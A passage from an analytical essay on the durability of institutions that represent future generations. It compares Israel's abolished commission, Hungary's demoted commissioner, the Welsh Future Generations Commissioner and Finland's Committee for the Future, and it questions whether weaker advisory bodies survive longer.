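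Another reader gave a different reason to prefer soft powers. Almost any programme can claim to serve future generations, whether it aims to preserve religious values, stop using natural resources or use them as fast as possible. Groups with very different aims would therefore have reason to seek control of a court or veto created for future generations. This argument does not depend on how long the Israeli commission lasted, and it may be a better reason for caution than John and MacAskill's.

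The *Medium Investigation* by Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their charitable giving, reprints the table from Jones and colleagues, with "veto legislation" still listed beside Israel. It was based on about fifteen days' research on democratic and institutional reform. Aidan Goth and Matt Lerner left Israel out of Founders Pledge's 2022 *Longtermist institutional reform report*. They named Finland, Singapore and the United Kingdom as recent successes, and thought that commissioners or committees for future generations could be particularly important. They too recommended starting cautiously, with research and building credibility, but their reason was uncertainty about what works and what might do harm. They also feared that concern for future generations could become attached to one American party, which would make progress much harder.

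By 2026 some people in the field wanted to give such institutions more powers. Several of the experts interviewed by Averchenkova and colleagues would strengthen the Welsh commissioner, for example with a right to start legal challenges. Averchenkova and colleagues leave Israel out of their table of institutions. They also recommend building public and political support gradually, and they borrow an idea from Jonathan Boston, a New Zealand scholar of public policy, that long-term government involves both demand, meaning what citizens and campaigners ask for, and supply, meaning what institutions can deliver. Lapid's commission began with almost no demand, and the groups that tried to save it in 2010 came too late.

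## Do Hungary, Wales and Finland support the same lesson?

Jones and colleagues based their warning about power on two offices, Israel's and Hungary's. Israel's had less power than they thought, which leaves Hungary's as the only remaining example. Wales and Finland have both kept their bodies, so they are relevant to the other half of the lesson, that weaker bodies last. The table compares all four, using Jones and colleagues' study and an overview of such offices that Hungary's ombudsman, the Commissioner for Fundamental Rights, compiled in about 2017.

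| | Israel | Hungary | Wales | Finland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Ordinary statute | Amendment to the ombudsman law | Ordinary statute | Parliamentary committee, permanent since 2000 |
| Position | Unit of parliament | Elected by parliament, independent of government | Appointed and funded by ministers, independent in its work | 17 members of parliament |
| Main powers | Opinions, access to information, short delays | Complaints, investigations, legal action | Advice, reviews, recommendations | Reports and statements |
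| Early support | One party leader | Campaign groups and several parties | Campaign groups and several parties | Several parties and the public |
| Lifespan | 2001–2006 | 2008–2012 in its full form | Since 2016 | Since 1993 |
| Present state | Abolished | Survives as a deputy ombudsman | In post, law due for review | Permanent committee |

### Hungary

In 2008 Hungary added a commissioner for future generations to its parliamentary ombudsmen, who had investigated complaints against the authorities since 1993. The commissioner had to be a lawyer specialising in environmental or conservation law who had stayed out of politics for four years. The job was to protect the constitutional right to a healthy environment, a much narrower remit than Shoham's twelve fields but with much stronger powers.

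Citizens could bring complaints, and the office handled more than 200 substantive cases a year, many of them successfully, according to Jones and colleagues. The commissioner could demand an end to activities that were damaging the environment, with the backing of the police and other enforcement bodies. Jones and colleagues suspected that this casework used up too much of the office's resources, which would have left less time for the distant future.

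In 2010 the right-wing party Fidesz came to power with enough seats to write a new constitution. A 2011 law merged Hungary's four commissioners into a single Commissioner for Fundamental Rights from 2012. The commissioner for future generations became one of the new commissioner's two deputies, with fewer powers and much less money.

Jones and colleagues think the commissioner's interventions against private and government interests probably created pressure to weaken the office. This is plausible, but they give no direct evidence, and the merger also included three other offices. The commissioner for minorities, who had no power to stop polluters, also became a deputy. The same majority wrote future generations into the new constitution, whose Article P obliges the state and everyone else to preserve natural resources and cultural assets for them. It is therefore unlikely that the majority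 opposed protecting future generations, though it might still have disliked a particular official. The general reform explains the timing and form of the demotion, and the office's power may explain why nobody made an exception for it.

The comparison with Israel fits poorly with the theory that politicians punish these offices for being powerful. The theory implies that Hungary's office should have fared worse, because its commissioner could take legal action, while Shoham could ask for a few days to review a bill. But Hungary kept its office in a reduced form, while Israel let its commission lapse.

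The deputy can propose that the Commissioner open an investigation or take a law to the Constitutional Court, but the Commissioner decides. The deputy can still monitor the national sustainable development strategy, suggest legislation and speak in public. In about 2017 the deputy had a secretariat of nine, more than the six posts Shoham's office had at the end.

In this weaker form, the office has had wide support. Parliament elected Gyula Bándi, an environmental lawyer, by 178 votes to 5 in 2017 (Daily News Hungary, *Environmental lawyer Bandi elected as green ombudsman*). In December 2022 it re-elected him for another six years, with 163 votes in favour (Commissioner for Fundamental Rights of Hungary, *Dr. Gyula Bándi re-elected as Deputy-Commissioner for Future Generations*, 2022). In about 2017, the Commissioner for Fundamental Rights listed the deputy's main subjects, which were mostly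 environmental and included biodiversity, clean air, soil protection and energy efficiency. Bándi has also commented on constitutional questions. After the Constitutional Court struck down part of Hungary's climate law in 2025, his statement *A jövő nemzedékek szószólójának közleménye* (2025) stressed the court's view that Article P also protects the climate.

Bándi was still deputy in March 2026, when he gave a talk on nature conservation law, *Miért szükséges, hogy a nemzet közös örökségét reálisan értékeljük?* (2026). But his fixed term may not protect him. In April the opposition Tisza party won 141 of the 199 seats, enough to amend the constitution (eucrim 2026). The new majority soon cut short the president's term, and the prime minister, Péter Magyar, announced a debate on the constitution for September, followed by a referendum, according to the Polish research institute IES (2026).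 The deputy's office therefore faces the same kind of upheaval as when it first lost its independence.

### Wales

Jones and colleagues' table lists the Welsh commissioner's recommendations as binding. If that were right, the commissioner would be a counterexample to their lesson, because the office has now lasted ten years.

The *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015* is weaker than that. Section 20 lets the Welsh commissioner review how well a public body takes account of the long-term effects of its work, demand relevant information and make recommendations. Under section 22, the body must "take all reasonable steps" to follow them unless it is satisfied that it has good reason not to or decides on a different course. It must publish its response and explain any refusal, an arrangement usually called "comply or explain".

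Even this duty covers only recommendations from a section 20 review. There have been two in ten years, both by the first Welsh commissioner, Sophie Howe. Her successor, Derek Walker, published 50 recommendations in 2025, but in a periodic report, so the duty to take reasonable steps does not apply to them. Walker told the Equality and Social Justice Committee of the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, that section 20 was his strongest power but "not a strong power", according to *Fit for the Future?* (2026), the committee's review of the Act's first decade. Howe told the same committee that the threat of a review had sometimes been enough to get action. Shoham's threat of delay had worked in much the same way in Israel.

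Correcting the table therefore helps Jones and colleagues' argument, because Wales becomes another advisory body that has survived.

Wales also had the organised demand that Lapid's commission lacked. In FDSD's 2017 interview *One Year On*, Anne Meikle of WWF Cymru, the Welsh arm of the conservation charity, recalled that environmental groups had lobbied for a commissioner independent of government and for stronger powers in the draft law. In 2010 the British government had scrapped its Sustainable Development Commission, which had no statute to protect it. Jones and colleagues report that this convinced people in Wales that such a body needed legislation behind it.

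The Welsh office's effects are harder to identify. The Auditor General for Wales concluded in 2025 that the Act was influencing planning and daily decisions but was "not driving the system-wide change that was intended". Official indicators for the same year showed healthy life expectancy falling and poverty persisting, though blaming one small office for these trends would be unfair. Several witnesses told the Senedd committee that they could not separate the Act's effects from those of other events, including Brexit and the pandemic.

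Walker's own figures, in the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Cymru Can* (2026), are more encouraging. Of the public bodies the Act covers, 89 percent had responded to his 50 recommendations, and they had adopted 22 percent of them and accepted 30 percent. All 13 public services boards, which are local partnerships, were working on climate risk assessments, compared with half before his report. The briefing also reports that 27 bodies back his call to become accredited Real Living Wage employers. That helps their present workers but benefits people not yet born rather indirectly, and as in Israel, much of the office's effort goes to people who are already alive.

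Critics' main complaint is that the Act is too hard to enforce. Nobody has used it successfully to challenge a public body's decision, and campaigners who tried to use it against planning decisions on fast-food outlets failed. Caer Smyth, a lawyer at Cardiff University, thought courts could enforce some of its duties, but these concern how public bodies make decisions, not what they decide. The committee consulted nearly 350 members of the public, few of whom knew about the Act.

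In this debate, the academics Suzanna Nesom and Eleanor Mackillop cited the Israeli case to the committee as a warning against overly powerful commissioners. In their account, Shoham's ability to delay legislation had led to the end of his post. The Knesset's record only partly supports that. Howe and the Auditor General also preferred to change the culture of public bodies by encouragement. The committee took a middle course. It recommended that the next government consider letting the Welsh commissioner start legal challenges, and consider moving the office's appointment and funding from ministers to the Senedd. The office was already short of money for reviews because a change in accounting rules had stopped Walker from saving up reserves to pay for them.

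Walker's term runs until 2030. Labour had led every Welsh government since devolution in 1999, so the office had never faced a change of ruling party until the May 2026 election. The first signs are favourable. Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party, promised in its manifesto to review the Act together with the Welsh commissioner, and Walker has offered in his briefing to help the new government do so.

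### Finland

In 1992 members of Finland's parliament asked the government for a report on long-term trends and decided to set up a temporary Committee for the Future to respond to it. Jones and colleagues date the committee's work from 1993, and parliament made the committee permanent in 2000. Its 17 members come from all the parties in proportion to their seats.

Every four years the Finnish government submits a report on the country's future, and parliament's Committee for the Future prepares the reply. The committee also advises other committees when they ask, studies the social effects of new technology and chooses some of its own subjects. It cannot investigate complaints and has little formal power over legislation.

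Jones and colleagues believe Finland's Committee for the Future has had a substantial impact, because it can put subjects on parliament's agenda and governments have tended to adopt its replies to their reports. This is fairly thin evidence of influence on policy. They name no law or budget that came out differently because of the committee, and a government can accept comments on a futures report without changing its plans. The committee has clearly lasted, and they treat this as a sign of a stable balance of power with the government. It may be, but a government also has little reason to close a committee that never gets in its way.

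Finland was also an unusually favourable setting. It already had a strong tradition of futures research, and the committee works with a research centre at the University of Turku. A parliament in a country without such a tradition might copy the committee and get much less from it.

### Do weaker bodies last longer?

With Wales corrected, all six of Jones and colleagues' cases fit their lesson. The two offices they regard as powerful, in Israel and Hungary, lost their position, while the four advisory ones, in Finland, Scotland, Singapore and Wales, were still running when they wrote. If power made no difference, there would be a one in fifteen chance that the two offices to lose their position were the two powerful ones.

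But advisory bodies can be shut down too. The Sustainable Development Commission analysed British departments' plans and often disagreed with government policy. Jones and colleagues, who discuss the commission but leave it out of their table, suspect that its criticism contributed to its closure. The Office of Technology Assessment, John and MacAskill's main precedent for research institutes, could only inform the US Congress. The Republicans won both houses in 1994, and the next year Congress stopped funding the office. The law that created it stayed in force, much as the Israeli law did after Shoham's commission closed.

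Adding these two bodies raises the chance of a coincidence from one in fifteen to about one in five. If Israel's commission is counted as advisory, which its actual powers justify, Hungary's is the only powerful office and the chance becomes one in two. This arithmetic wrongly assumes that the eight cases are a random sample, but it shows how much the pattern depends on how one or two offices are classified.

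There is also some evidence in the other direction, that an office with strong powers of investigation can last. New Zealand's Parliamentary Commissioner for the Environment, created in 1986, can summon people and question them under oath, which Shoham never could. The commissioner cannot reverse anyone's decisions and deals with the environment more than with future generations as such, but the Hungarian ombudsman's overview listed the office as active three decades after its creation.

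### Other explanations

Political support, rather than weakness, may explain why some of these institutions survived. Support from whoever governs later seems to matter more than cross-party support at the start. The Finnish committee, the Welsh office and the Hungarian commissioner all began with cross-party support, but it did not protect the commissioner once a new party held two-thirds of the seats. All four losses followed a change in power: a new Speaker and prime minister in Israel, Fidesz's victory in Hungary, the coalition that replaced Labour in Britain in 2010, and the Republican majority in Congress.

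Some of the surviving institutions have never faced a change of government. Wales had one leading party until 2026, and Jones and colleagues note that a single party had governed Singapore for half a century. Finland's committee has outlasted many changes of government, so its record is much more impressive.

Finland's committee may have lasted because sitting politicians run it. A new majority already has members on the committee, and closing it would take seats away from colleagues in every party. The American case complicates this explanation, because a board of senators and representatives, split evenly between the parties, oversaw the Office of Technology Assessment. But that board supervised a staff of experts, while the Finnish politicians do the committee's work themselves, and politicians may defend their own seats harder than the jobs of their staff.

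A public following seems neither necessary nor sufficient to protect such an office. Hungarian citizens used their commissioner's complaints service, and campaign groups had backed the office, but it still lost its independence. The Welsh office has survived although few people seem to know the law behind it. Organised groups may matter more than general awareness, at least while a law is being written.

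Constitutional entrenchment has a poor record here, though Hungary is the only case. Jones and colleagues point out that a constitution can protect an office against everything short of sweeping change, and Hungary went through sweeping change. An ordinary statute has been enough in Wales so far. A statute offers more protection than the Sustainable Development Commission had, but in Israel and the United States it could not make politicians fill a post or fund an office.

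Cost is a weak explanation of why governments close such bodies, because most are cheap. The economist Calvin Jones told the Senedd committee that the Welsh office gets £1.6 million a year to guide a public sector that spends almost £30 billion. Money matters more as a means of weakening an office, because whoever controls the budget can cut its funding without having to argue that future people do not matter.

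There are too few cases to separate these explanations, and the cases are not independent, since the Welsh learned from the British closure. The cases are also well known partly because of how they turned out. A parliament's abolition of a powerful guardian for future generations draws attention, as does a committee that lasts thirty years and is copied elsewhere. A weak advisory council that a minister quietly allows to lapse does not, so the usual lists probably include too few failures of weak bodies, which makes such bodies look safer than they are.

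John and MacAskill's advice to start softly and add power later needs different evidence, namely an office that began with weak powers, lasted, gained stronger ones and then survived. Wales comes closest. Its office began with weak powers and has lasted, but has not gained stronger ones. The last Labour government told the Senedd committee that it saw no need for stronger enforcement, and Plaid Cymru has promised a review, which may or may not lead to new powers.
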